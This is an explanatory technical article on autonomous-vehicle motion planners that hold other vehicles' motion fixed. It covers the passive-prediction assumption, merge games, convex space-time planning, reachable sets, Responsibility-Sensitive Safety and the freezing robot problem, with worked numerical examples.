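# Treating surrounding vehicles as passive in autonomous-driving motion planning, and what this does to strategic behaviour

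## What does it mean for a motion planner to treat other vehicles as passive?

Motion planning in automated driving is the task of choosing the path and speed a vehicle will follow over the next few seconds. The plan has to keep the vehicle on the road, within the limits of its tyres and brakes, and clear of other road users. Staying clear of others is the hardest of these because they move, and how they move depends partly on what the automated vehicle does. For example, a driver on a motorway may slow down to let a merging car in, or speed up to keep it out. Many motion planners start from a forecast of where the other vehicles will go, hold that forecast fixed, and search for a path that avoids the predicted positions. These planners treat the other vehicles as passive, meaning that they may move but do not respond to the automated vehicle.

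Researchers call the automated vehicle the ego vehicle, and the road users near it surrounding agents, whether a person or a computer drives them.

### From sensors to steering

The classical software for an automated vehicle is a chain of modules, each feeding the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a version in which cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply raw data, and a localisation module finds the vehicle's position on a map. Perception turns the data into objects with positions and velocities. Prediction forecasts their motion over the next several seconds. Planning uses that forecast to produce a trajectory for the automated (ego) vehicle, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. A trajectory gives the vehicle's position and heading at each moment, so two trajectories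 along the same line can differ in whether the vehicle reaches a crossing before or after a lorry.

Planning itself is often an optimisation problem. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, a study of how prediction and planning modules work together, write it in this form:

$$\min_{z,\,u}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} J_k(z_k,u_k) + J_N(z_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,u_k),\ \ z_k\in\mathcal{Z},\ \ u_k\in\mathcal{U}$$

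Here $z_k$ is the ego vehicle's state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the control input, and $f$ is a model of the vehicle's physics. $J$ is the cost, a number that grows as the driving gets worse. For motorway driving, *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost that sums squared deviations from a desired speed and lane, and adds penalties for accelerating and changing lanes. The sets $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ encode hard constraints, such as actuator limits, road boundaries and collision avoidance. The trajectories that satisfy these constraints form the feasible set, which the planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest cost.

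To enforce the rule against collisions, a motion planner needs the future positions of other vehicles, which no sensor can measure. In a modular system, the prediction module supplies these positions.

Under the receding-horizon principle, the vehicle carries out only the first control input of each plan, then plans again from its new position. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) follows this principle. The experiments in *ASSCG* (2026) ran at ten steps a second on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, and each plan reached eight seconds ahead. At that rate, the vehicle drives about an eightieth of a plan before the next one replaces it. *Reliable and Real-Time Highway Trajectory Planning via Hybrid Learning-Optimization Frameworks* (2025) reports an average computing time of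 54 milliseconds per planning cycle, within its budget of 100.

### The assumption in symbols

Let $H$ stand for the history at the moment of planning: the recent motion of all the vehicles, the ego vehicle included, along with the map and the traffic lights. Let $X$ be a trajectory that the ego vehicle might follow, and $Y$ the future motion of the surrounding agents. A passive planner uses the forecast $p(Y \mid H)$, the probability of each future motion given the history. Mustafa and colleagues contrast this with $p(Y \mid H, X)$, in which the forecast also depends on the ego vehicle's own plan. Passive treatment amounts to assuming that, for any two candidate plans $X$ and $X'$,

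$$p(Y \mid H, X) = p(Y \mid H, X') = p(Y \mid H).$$

A motion planner that treats other vehicles as passive assumes that the car coming up behind in the next lane will do the same things with the same probabilities whether the ego vehicle moves over or stays in its lane.

A planner that treats other vehicles as passive fixes its collision limits before the search begins, then looks for the best route through a fixed feasible region of space and time. If the other vehicles' motion $Y$ depends on the planner's own motion $X$, that region changes with every candidate plan.

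A forecast can be sophisticated and still be passive in this sense. Since $H$ contains the ego vehicle's past motion, a learned model can pick up that drivers tend to brake for a car that has been drifting towards their lane. It can also capture how the surrounding agents influence one another. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models, often labelled interaction-aware, are now widely used. A model with this label is still passive unless its forecast depends on the candidate plan $X$.

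| Treatment | What the planner takes the other vehicle to do | Passive? |
|---|---|---|
| Static obstacle | Stay where it is now | Yes |
| Constant-velocity forecast | Keep its present speed and direction | Yes |
| Learned, unconditioned forecast | Follow one of several likely trajectories inferred from the scene so far, $p(Y \mid H)$ | Yes |
| Worst-case set | Make the most damaging move within a set of possible motions | Yes, if the set is the same for every ego plan |
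| Ego-conditioned prediction | Follow a trajectory forecast separately for each candidate ego plan, $p(Y \mid H, X)$ | No |
| Strategic agent | Choose its own plan to suit its own goals, given the ego vehicle's plan | No |

The methods in the passive rows vary widely in complexity. The largest learned predictor that Bouzidi and colleagues tested has 65 million parameters, while a constant-velocity model takes one line of arithmetic. Both produce predictions that stay the same whatever the ego vehicle plans.

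Worst-case planning is the least obvious example of treating other vehicles as passive. *Rethinking the Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning-Based Automated Driving* (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), a review of how planners use forecasts, defines it as picking the plan whose most costly scenario has the lowest cost. The other car is passive because the moves open to it are the same whichever plan is considered, and the ego vehicle can do nothing to make a dangerous move less likely. It looks like an opponent because its most damaging move may differ from plan to plan.

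### Moving traffic and frequent replanning

A planner can treat a vehicle as passive and still predict that it will move. A constant-velocity forecast places a car travelling at 30 metres a second 240 metres further on by the end of an eight-second plan, so a planner that uses this forecast can plan to pull in behind that car. Only planners that treat other vehicles as static obstacles assume that they stay where they are.

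A passive planner still reacts to what other drivers do. Suppose the ego vehicle needs to change lanes, and the planner forecasts that the car behind in the next lane will hold its speed, leaving no gap. The plan is to wait. If the other driver then eases off for their own reasons, the next planning cycle, a tenth of a second later, makes a new forecast from the updated history, and the plan may now be to change lanes. However, the planner cannot choose to edge towards the lane marking in order to make the other driver ease off. Edging over would change the history and therefore later forecasts, but the planner does not account for that effect when it compares plans.

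Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, draw the same line with the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, where the oncoming driver may or may not yield. A planner can prepare for both cases, with one branch for turning and another for waiting. Rhinehart and colleagues call this passive contingency if the planner leaves out the ego vehicle's influence on the other driver. Active contingency includes that influence. The car enters the junction partly in order to find out whether the other driver will yield, and keeps a fallback in case they do not. (In their usage "passive" describes the planner's contingency and not the other car, though the omission is the same one.)

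Treating other vehicles as passive hardly matters much of the time. Bouzidi and colleagues note that most recorded scenarios in nuPlan, as in many driving datasets, involve constant speed or standing still, with little interaction. The assumption matters more in merges, narrow gaps and unprotected turns, where it can produce the freezing robot problem, in which a planner stops or hesitates because its forecasts leave no path that it counts as safe.

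### A merge as a game

Game theory has terms for what a planner leaves out when it treats other vehicles as passive. Suppose a driver on a slip road wants to join a lane where another car is approaching. The merging driver can go or wait, and the driver in the lane can hold speed or ease off. Waiting delays the merging driver by six seconds, easing off delays the other driver by one, and the two collide if the merging driver goes while the other holds speed.

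An agent's best response is its best choice given what the others choose. Here, the merging driver's best response is to go if the driver in the lane eases off, and to wait if that driver holds speed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. This merge has two. In one, the merging driver goes and the driver in the lane eases off, for a total delay of one second. In the other, the merging driver waits and the driver in the lane holds speed, for a total delay of six seconds.

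A passive planner in the merging car also computes a best response, but to a forecast of the other car's motion. If the forecast is that the other car will hold its speed, the best response is to wait. The merging car then ends up in the six-second equilibrium, and its planner never compares that outcome with the better one.

In a leader-follower model, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game, one agent commits first and the other responds. Here, the merging car goes first if it leads, because the other driver's best response is then to slow down. It waits if the driver in the lane leads.

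Which model suits real traffic is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, assigns merges and roundabouts to Nash models, because the drivers respond to each other, and reserves leader-follower models for cases where it is clearer who commits first. The result of a leader-follower model depends on which driver leads, as *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, and on what the model assumes about the follower. Researchers have mostly picked a structure in advance and tested the behaviour it generates. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) argues that, as a result, the structure of real interactions is still poorly understood.

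Driving also calls for a refinement of the Nash equilibrium, because one car's plan reduces the road space available to another. In Käfer and colleagues' formulation, vehicle $i$ chooses a plan $\theta_i$ from a feasible set $\Theta_i(\theta_{-i})$ that depends on the plans $\theta_{-i}$ of all the others. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each vehicle, in which no vehicle can lower its own cost $J_i$ by switching to another plan in $\Theta_i(\theta_{-i})$ while the others keep theirs.

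Käfer and colleagues let the vehicles take turns planning, with each treating the others' current trajectories as fixed. A single turn is therefore an ordinary passive planning problem, but the whole procedure is a game because the other vehicles then replan in response.

### Who leads, and how common passive planning is

Hagedorn and colleagues classify planners by which side leads, using terms that go back to Rhinehart and colleagues. A human-leader system forecasts the motion of surrounding vehicles first and then plans the ego vehicle's motion from that forecast, so it treats those vehicles as passive ("human" here means the surrounding vehicle, whoever drives it). In their lane-change example, the system checks three candidate plans against three forecast motions of the other car, chooses the cautious plan, and never reaches the target lane.

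A robot-leader system instead starts from candidate ego plans, forecasts how the other car will react to each, and may pull out because it expects the other car to brake. Hagedorn and colleagues think this is likely to make the planner overconfident. Rhinehart and colleagues expected planners that fix all their future actions in advance to be too cautious, because a car that cannot adapt its plan to what it sees next does best to wait outside the junction. The two concerns are compatible, since a planner with a fixed plan will be bold when it predicts that others will give way and timid when it is unsure whether they will.

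Joint systems choose one scenario for all the vehicles using a single shared objective, so they rely on the other drivers to act as that scenario requires. In a co-leader system, the ego vehicle and the other vehicles influence each other, but the others' reactions remain uncertain, so the plan has to allow for more than one.

In the 2024 revision of their review of deep-learning planners, Hagedorn and colleagues found that the most common design was sequential, with separate steps for prediction and planning. Most sequential systems were human-leader designs. They also found that joint and co-leader designs became more common from the end of 2022.

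Later papers describe modular systems in the same way. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, still call prediction followed by planning the predominant order. They add that the strongest planners on nuPlan that reason about surrounding agents at all do so through constant-velocity forecasts. Hagedorn co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent check, but Ullrich and colleagues, who have no such link, also describe the current state of the art as mainly modular, with prediction and planning traditionally in sequence. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, an undated research page from the Technical University of Munich, says that most trajectory planners assume road users are independent.

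Applying this finding to the cars now on sale or in service would be a mistake. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a decisive shift by 2024–2025 towards end-to-end systems, which learn the whole mapping from sensor data to driving commands. Tesla replaced its driving stack with a single neural network in 2024. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one decoder that both predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the vehicle's trajectories, and distinguishes this architecture from both modular and purely end-to-end ones. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that the term "end-to-end" has become loose and now covers systems that keep a good deal of internal structure.

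An engineer can see from a modular planner's design whether its forecast of other vehicles takes the candidate plan into account. The design of a single network trained to imitate human drivers doesn't show this. Hagedorn and colleagues class such a network's relation to other agents as unknown, because it may or may not have learned from those drivers to anticipate how others will react. Only testing how it drives can settle the question.

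## Why do planners that search for a feasible path hold other vehicles' motion fixed?

A fixed forecast of other vehicles' motion turns driving in traffic into a geometry problem that computers can handle. However, it also excludes some manoeuvres that other drivers would readily make room for. Engineers accept this limitation for several reasons, only some of them mathematical.

### Other cars as obstacles in space and time

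*Partitioning of the Free Space-Time for On-Road Navigation of Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Altché and de La Fortelle, 2018) sets out the geometry for a single automated car. The road can be drawn as a flat map, with time as the vertical axis. A parked car is then an upright column, and a moving car is a leaning one, because it covers a different patch of road at each moment. Everything outside the columns is free space-time, and every collision-free trajectory is a path through it.

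To place the columns, Altché and de La Fortelle assume that the planner has the other cars' exact future positions. They add that a probabilistic forecast would also work if the planner kept only points that are free with some chosen probability. In both cases, the columns stay fixed while the planner searches.

In their main example, the ego vehicle is behind a slow car and a second car is about to pass. The ego vehicle can stay behind the slow car, overtake before the second car comes through, or overtake afterwards. No series of small adjustments turns one of these manoeuvres into another without hitting a column on the way. The free space-time is therefore not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can pass outside it. As a result, an optimiser that improves a plan in small steps can settle on the best version of the wrong manoeuvre.

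Altché and de La Fortelle divide the free space-time into convex cells, according to whether the ego vehicle is in front of, behind, to the left or to the right of each other car. Cells that touch are neighbours in a graph, and a route through the graph is a manoeuvre, such as waiting for the second car and then pulling out. Once the planner has picked a route, finding the best trajectory along it is easy, because the computing time grows at most with the cube of the number of cars multiplied by the number of time steps. Picking the route is hard, because the number of cells at any moment can grow as $4^N$ for $N$ other cars.

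With two other cars and a ten-second plan, a desktop computer took 2.5 milliseconds to make the cells, 27.6 to search the graph and less than one to compute the final trajectory. The cells did not save time, since a standard solver that handled the whole problem at once needed only 14 milliseconds, but they let the planner measure how long each manoeuvre would remain possible. When Altché and de La Fortelle required a margin of at least one second, their planner ruled out overtaking ahead of the second car, the riskier manoeuvre that the standard solver chose. Such a margin protects against small timing errors in the forecast, but the forecast still does not depend on what the ego vehicle does.

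### Safe gaps as a graph

Käfer and colleagues apply graphs of convex sets, a newer form of the same idea, to motorway driving. In their game, each vehicle plans its own trajectory on its turn, with the other trajectories held fixed.

Let $s$ be distance along the road, $s_j(t)$ the position of car $j$ at time $t$, and $d$ the separation that the ego vehicle has to keep. For each car in a lane, the planner marks a forbidden interval

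$$\bigl(s_j(t)-d,\ \ s_j(t)+d\bigr).$$

The planner removes all the forbidden intervals from a lane, and the stretches that remain are the safe gaps. Each gap in each lane at each time step becomes one vertex of the graph. A vertex stands for all the positions inside the gap combined with all the speeds the ego vehicle may drive at, and the planner can choose any of them.

Edges join gaps at one time step to gaps at the next. The planner draws an edge only between gaps in the same lane or in adjacent lanes, and an edge is usable only if the ego vehicle can make the move within its limits on acceleration:

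$$s(t+1)=s(t)+\Delta t\,v(t),\qquad v(t+1)=v(t)+\Delta t\,a(t),\qquad a_{\min}\le a(t)\le a_{\max}.$$

It also leaves out lane changes that would conflict with a car alongside. Each edge adds to the driving cost, and the plan is the path with the lowest total cost from the ego vehicle's current gap to any gap at the final time step.

The graph stays fairly small. With one other car in each of three lanes, every lane has a gap in front of that car and a gap behind it, so thirty time steps give 180 vertices. But the weight of an edge, unlike a distance on a road map, depends on the exact position and speed the planner picks at each end. Finding the path with the lowest total weight is therefore NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

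Käfer and colleagues handle this by relaxing the problem. In the exact problem, each edge has a variable that must be either zero or one. The relaxed problem allows any value from zero to one, so a solution can split the car between two routes. The relaxed problem is convex, so a solver can find its true minimum. If every variable in that solution is zero or one, it is also the best plan for the original problem. This happened in all their simulations, but they don't prove that it always will.

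The full game is tractable but not yet fast enough to use while driving. Solving it for six vehicles took 297 seconds on a laptop, or roughly 25 seconds for each single-vehicle plan, and the plans settled after two rounds.

### Why the gaps have to stay still

The method requires $s_j(t)$ to be a known number. The rule "stay at least 15 metres ahead of the rear car" then becomes $s(t)\ge s_j(t)+15$, where the right-hand side is constant. Rules of this form divide a lane into intervals, which are always convex.

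Now suppose the rear car's position depends on the ego vehicle's whole plan $X$. The rule becomes $s(t)\ge s_j(t;X)+15$, and the plans that satisfy it need not form a convex set. In one safe plan, the ego vehicle stays in its lane and the rear car keeps its speed. In another, the ego vehicle indicates early and moves over firmly, and the rear driver makes room. A plan halfway between them is a hesitant drift towards the lane marking, to which the rear driver may not respond. The average of two safe plans can therefore be unsafe, which violates the convexity that a convex optimiser relies on.

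If other vehicles reacted to the planned path, whether a gap exists at a given time step would depend on the path taken to reach it, so the planner could not build the graph's vertices before searching. Käfer and colleagues therefore rebuild each vehicle's graph on each of its turns instead of using a single graph for the whole game.

The rule would still be linear under some kinds of response, such as the rear car falling back by an amount proportional to a quantity in the ego plan, like speed. The planner could also treat the rear car's position as a second variable and choose both cars' motions together, but this would wrongly assume that it controls the other car.

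Assuming that others follow fixed trajectories suits some other robots much better than it suits vehicles on a motorway. *Space-Time Graphs of Convex Sets for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) adds time to the graph as an extra dimension. A later version, *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets* (2026), cuts each trajectory that a robot has reserved out of the free space and splits what remains into new convex sets. The assumption is close to the truth there because each robot, unlike a vehicle on a motorway, has reserved a trajectory and is supposed to follow it.

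### A merge that the planner rules out

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to move into a lane where two cars are travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h), one 24 metres behind the other. The planner requires a separation of $d=15$ metres from each, measured between the cars' centres. If positions are measured from the rear car, the ego vehicle has to be at 15 metres or more to be far enough ahead of that car, and at $24-15=9$ metres or less to be far enough behind the front one. The safe interval $[15,\,9]$ is therefore empty.

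If the forecast has both cars holding their speed, the interval is empty at every time step, so the graph has no vertex between them and the planner reports that merging there is infeasible. Raising the penalty for staying in the old lane would make no difference, because penalties only rank the paths that exist.

If the rear driver slows by one metre per second, from 90 km/h to a little over 86, the gap grows by a metre every second. After six seconds it is 30 metres long and has one safe position, exactly 15 metres from each car. After eight seconds the gap is 32 metres and the safe interval is $[15,\,17]$. The rear driver is then eight metres behind where they would have been at 90 km/h, or about a third of a second of travel.

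Many drivers would slow down to let in a car that is indicating. The planner cannot take this into account because it does not link the rear driver's move to the ego vehicle's, and a better fixed forecast would not solve the problem. If the rear car is forecast to hold its speed, the gap never appears. If it is forecast to slow down, the gap appears under every plan, including those in which the ego vehicle gives no sign of wanting to merge and the rear driver has no reason to slow. A forecast that includes both possibilities doesn't help either if the plan has to be safe in both cases, since the gap closes when the rear car holds its speed.

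"Infeasible" therefore means only that no plan keeps the required separation if the other two cars move as forecast. The road and the ego vehicle's engine may still allow the merge.

### Testing, computing time and trust in other drivers

Convexity is only part of the explanation, because many planners that hold forecasts fixed do not use graphs of convex sets. Their designers chose fixed forecasts for practical reasons.

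One reason is the division of labour. If the forecast does not depend on the plan, one team can build the predictor and another the planner, and they need to agree only on the format of the data passed between them. *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Li, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a current design of this kind. For each surrounding vehicle, a model lists the manoeuvres the vehicle might make, discards the unlikely ones, and uses the rest to work out where it could be. The optimiser then has to find a plan that stays clear of all those positions with a set probability, and that plan does not feed back into the forecast.

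Holding other vehicles' motion fixed also makes prediction easier to test. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that engineers can check a perception system offline against recordings with known answers, but cannot check a planner this way because other drivers react to what it does. They calculate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show by driving alone that it causes fewer than one fatality per billion hours, and it would have to start again after any change to the planning code. A fixed forecast can be checked offline, because a recording shows where every vehicle went. This benefit is limited, since a predictor and a planner that each perform well when tested alone can still behave badly together once real drivers respond to them.

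A forecast that depends on the ego plan is much harder to check or train, because each recording shows what followed one ego plan, not how others would have responded to a different one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FeasibleFlow*, give this as their reason for keeping the forecast separate from the plan. Their system, built at Bosch, is an end-to-end planner that learns a map of where the ego vehicle could safely be at each future moment. The map influences the plan but is not affected by it. Planners can therefore still treat other vehicles as passive after moving from modular software to a single network.

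Computing time also matters, because the planner has perhaps a tenth of a second. If five surrounding cars can each respond in three ways, every candidate plan has $3^5=243$ joint outcomes. Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, chose not to model how vehicles depend on one another, on the grounds that the dependencies are usually unknown and the combined systems are large and hard to analyse. For roads with one lane in each direction, they used a rule that needs less computation. A following car cannot get further than the furthest point the car in front could reach, so the predictor rules out any position beyond that point.

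Safety is probably the strongest argument for holding other vehicles' motion fixed. Suppose the planner in the merge example assumes the rear driver will slow down, and aims for a point 16 metres behind the front car. If the rear driver does not slow down and the ego vehicle fails to back out in time, it ends up 8 metres ahead of the rear car, centre to centre. With cars five metres long, that leaves three metres between bumpers at 90 km/h. Wrongly expecting the driver to yield can therefore cause a crash, while wrongly expecting the driver to hold speed only delays the ego vehicle by a few seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include "right-of-way is given, not taken" among the five rules on which they build their safety model.

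This is a good argument against depending on cooperation but a weaker one against predicting it, because a planner that uses active contingency can move towards the gap and still keep a way out.

### Planning for everything another car could do

A single forecast can be wrong, and for some engineers a probability is not good enough either. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, argue that probabilistic methods can estimate the chance of a collision but cannot prove that a manoeuvre is free of one. They compute a reachable set instead, which contains every state the other vehicle could be in at a given time:

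$$\mathcal{R}(t)=\{\,x(t)\ :\ x(0)\in\mathcal{X}_0,\ \ u(\tau)\in\mathcal{U}\ \text{ for all } \tau\le t\,\}.$$

Here $x$ is the other vehicle's state, $\mathcal{X}_0$ is the set of states it might be in now, given sensor error, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of steering and pedal inputs its driver could make. The forbidden region is the road that the vehicle could cover from any of these states. If the ego trajectory stays out of that region at every moment, no action in $\mathcal{U}$ by the other driver can cause a collision.

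Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, use physics and traffic law to limit the set of predicted motions. By default, a car can brake or accelerate at no more than 8 m/s², and engine power limits its acceleration further at high speeds. It may exceed the speed limit by up to 20 per cent. It may not reverse, drive on the wrong side of the road or ignore another vehicle's priority. These assumptions about lawful driving make the set smaller than the set of all physically possible motions.

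The reachable set still grows quickly. With these default values, a car travelling at 25 metres a second on a straight road with a limit of 100 km/h could occupy positions spanning about 5 metres after one second, 20 metres after two and 45 metres after three, mostly because it might brake hard. In their earlier paper on interaction, Koschi and Althoff therefore recommend planning over two horizons, with an ordinary forecast for the long plan and reachable sets to guarantee the safety of the next few seconds. *SanDRA* (2025) similarly uses the other cars' most likely trajectories to narrow down the options and their reachable sets to define which states are forbidden.

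Reachable sets can also be used to check plans made by another program. Pek, Koschi and Althoff say in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that their version fits easily into existing planning software. Koschi and Althoff's 2020 paper describes such a check on a BMW in a car park. The car followed a fixed path at two metres a second, and its planner had no information about pedestrians. The checking program added a braking manoeuvre to the end of each new plan and approved the result only if it stayed clear of everywhere a pedestrian could be. Otherwise the car carried on with the last approved plan, which ended in a stop. When a pedestrian stood in the way, the car stopped, then set off again once the pedestrian had walked away.

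The guarantee depends on its assumptions. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines its goal, "legal safety", as the ego vehicle never causing an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. When another road user breaks a rule, CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a prediction tool from the same line of work, stops assuming that road user will obey it, which enlarges the predicted set and leaves the ego vehicle less room.

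Koschi and Althoff tested how often this happens during four drives on public roads near Munich in March 2019. Cars exceeded the assumed acceleration limit in only 0.03 per cent of cases, while pedestrians exceeded theirs in about 7 per cent. Most violations of the assumptions came from sensor errors or gaps in the map. Prediction took just under 10 milliseconds per cycle on average, and the planner nearly always found a safe trajectory. In one of the few failures, the software lacked information about priority at a junction, so the oncoming car's reachable set covered the ego vehicle's lane.

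An important limitation of these results is that no driver in the test could respond to the planner's plans. The test car computed the forecasts as it drove, but the researchers ran the planner afterwards on the recordings because they did not yet have official approval to let it steer.

A reachable set does include cooperative behaviour, such as the rear car in the merge example slowing by one metre a second. But the planner has to avoid the whole set, which also includes the car holding its speed or accelerating, so adding possible behaviours can only shrink the space left for the planner. With the default values above, after two seconds the rear car could be 4 metres further forward than if it had held its speed, and the front car could be 16 metres further back. The 24-metre gap between them would then be shorter than a car.

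Hidden vehicles make this worse. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early planners that allowed for an infinitely long vehicle coming out from behind every obstruction at top speed and warns that such caution can cause deadlock in dense traffic.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a safety guarantee that a car could keep without blocking the road. They note that absolute safety is impossible, since a car boxed in on a busy motorway can do nothing if the drivers around it decide to hit it. Human drivers make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns those assumptions into formulas.

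The best known is for following another car. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, during which it may even be accelerating at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and it then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. To stop without touching the front car, it needs a distance of at least

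$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+ .$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Take both cars at 25 metres a second, with a response time of half a second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car. (These values are only for illustration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the real ones.) Then

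$$d_{\min}=12.5+0.25+84.5-39.1\approx 58\ \text{metres}.$$

Most of that distance comes from the assumption that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear one. If both brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to about 16 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, it would rise to 97 metres, and the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a trade-off in which harsher assumptions about others hold more often but make driving very defensive. Traffic could not flow normally if everyone assumed the car ahead could stop instantly.

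When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS prescribes how each car must respond, and a following car must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every car complies. They wrote the rules so that a car can consider each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest resulting limit, which keeps the computation small. They considered what would happen if a car also had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind. That duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the software would then have to consider all the vehicles together.

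Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as more a way of breaking safety down into concrete conditions that a program can check than a method of driving. RSS does not choose manoeuvres, so an engineer can apply it to the output of almost any planner.

The RSS paper also rejects the principle behind the failed merge. It says that an automated car that changed lanes only where everyone else could continue undisturbed would be over-cautious and would block traffic. Under RSS, the ego vehicle may pull out in front of a faster car if it leaves enough distance for that car to brake. RSS thus counts on a response from the other driver, but only a minimum one, which is to brake at a set rate once the situation has become dangerous. This duty is the same whatever the ego vehicle plans. RSS does not estimate whether the driver behind would ease off for an indicator or speed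 up to close the gap. With the values used above, it would also forbid the merge in the example, since even the wider gap of 32 metres is far less than the 58 metres that the ego vehicle would need behind the front car alone.

Koschi and Althoff's software imposes a similar duty when it computes reachable sets, by assuming that other cars will keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle. They describe the resulting forecast as interaction-aware. But the software calculates that distance from the ego vehicle's current position, speed and lane, plus an assumed gentle acceleration, so the reachable set is the same for every candidate plan.

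### What counts as reasonable

RSS and reachable sets both need someone to decide which behaviour a planner has to allow for. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a range of scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains the phrase with the example of a driver passing a pedestrian who could physically jump into the road at any moment. It raises the question of whether a human driver would plan for that or rely on what experience makes it reasonable to expect.

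According to IEEE's working group, the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and complying with it does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe. The group has since produced a guide, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to find and validate values for the assumptions, and IEEE has approved an amendment to the standard.

Bounds like these can make a planner less cautious. If regulators agreed that a planner need not allow for braking harder than 6 m/s², the safe following distance in the example above would fall from 58 metres to 45. But the planner still cannot predict which behaviour within the bounds its own next move would make more likely.

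## What does leaving out the response do to the vehicle's own driving?

Planners that treat other road users as passive are prone to the freezing robot problem, first studied in robots that move among pedestrians. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) writes that once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres even though a workable path usually exists. Some researchers attribute this to forecasts that are too uncertain, but Trautman and his co-author Andreas Krause attribute it to forecasts that leave out how people respond to the robot, and if they are right, better prediction alone will not solve the problem.

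### How uncertainty closes a gap

Suppose two cars in the next lane are 60 metres apart, measured between their centres, and the planner requires 15 metres of separation from each. Thirty metres of the gap are safe now. The forecast has both cars holding their speed, but each speed is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one metre a second. After $t$ seconds, the position of each car has a standard deviation of $t$ metres. A planner that allows for two standard deviations gives up another $2t$ metres at each end of the gap, which leaves

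$$60-(2\times 15)-(2\times 2t)\;=\;30-4t\ \ \text{metres}.$$

The safe stretch is 22 metres long after two seconds and 10 metres long after five, and after seven and a half seconds there is none left. An eight-second plan that ends in the gap is therefore infeasible, even though neither driver has done anything to close the gap.

Because the two forecasts are independent, the calculation includes futures in which the rear driver speeds up, the front driver slows down, and both ignore the car between them. Crowds are harder still, since people can turn in any direction. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) uses the term "uncertainty explosion" for the result, in which the areas that nearby people might occupy combine to block every move open to the robot.

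*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) summarises a remedy that relies on replanning. It keeps the spread of the forecast at the level of the sensors' measurement error, on the grounds that the robot will observe people again before it reaches them. In the example, the safe stretch would then stay close to 30 metres for the whole plan. This would prevent freezing if uncertainty were the only cause.

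### Why a perfect forecast may not help

In 2010, as Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, recount, Trautman and Krause argued that the fault lies deeper. Let $X$ be the robot's path, $Y$ the paths of everyone else, and $c(X,Y)$ the cost, which combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. Let $\pi$ be any rule that picks the robot's next move from what it has observed so far. If $Y$ does not depend on what the robot does, then

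$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_Y\bigl[c(\pi,Y)\bigr]\ \ \ge\ \ \mathbb{E}_Y\Bigl[\min_X\, c(X,Y)\Bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the average cost for a robot that knows everybody's path in advance. No rule can do better, because knowing more never makes the best available path worse. Narrower forecasts and faster replanning can lower the left-hand side only as far as the right-hand side, which may itself be very high in a dense crowd.

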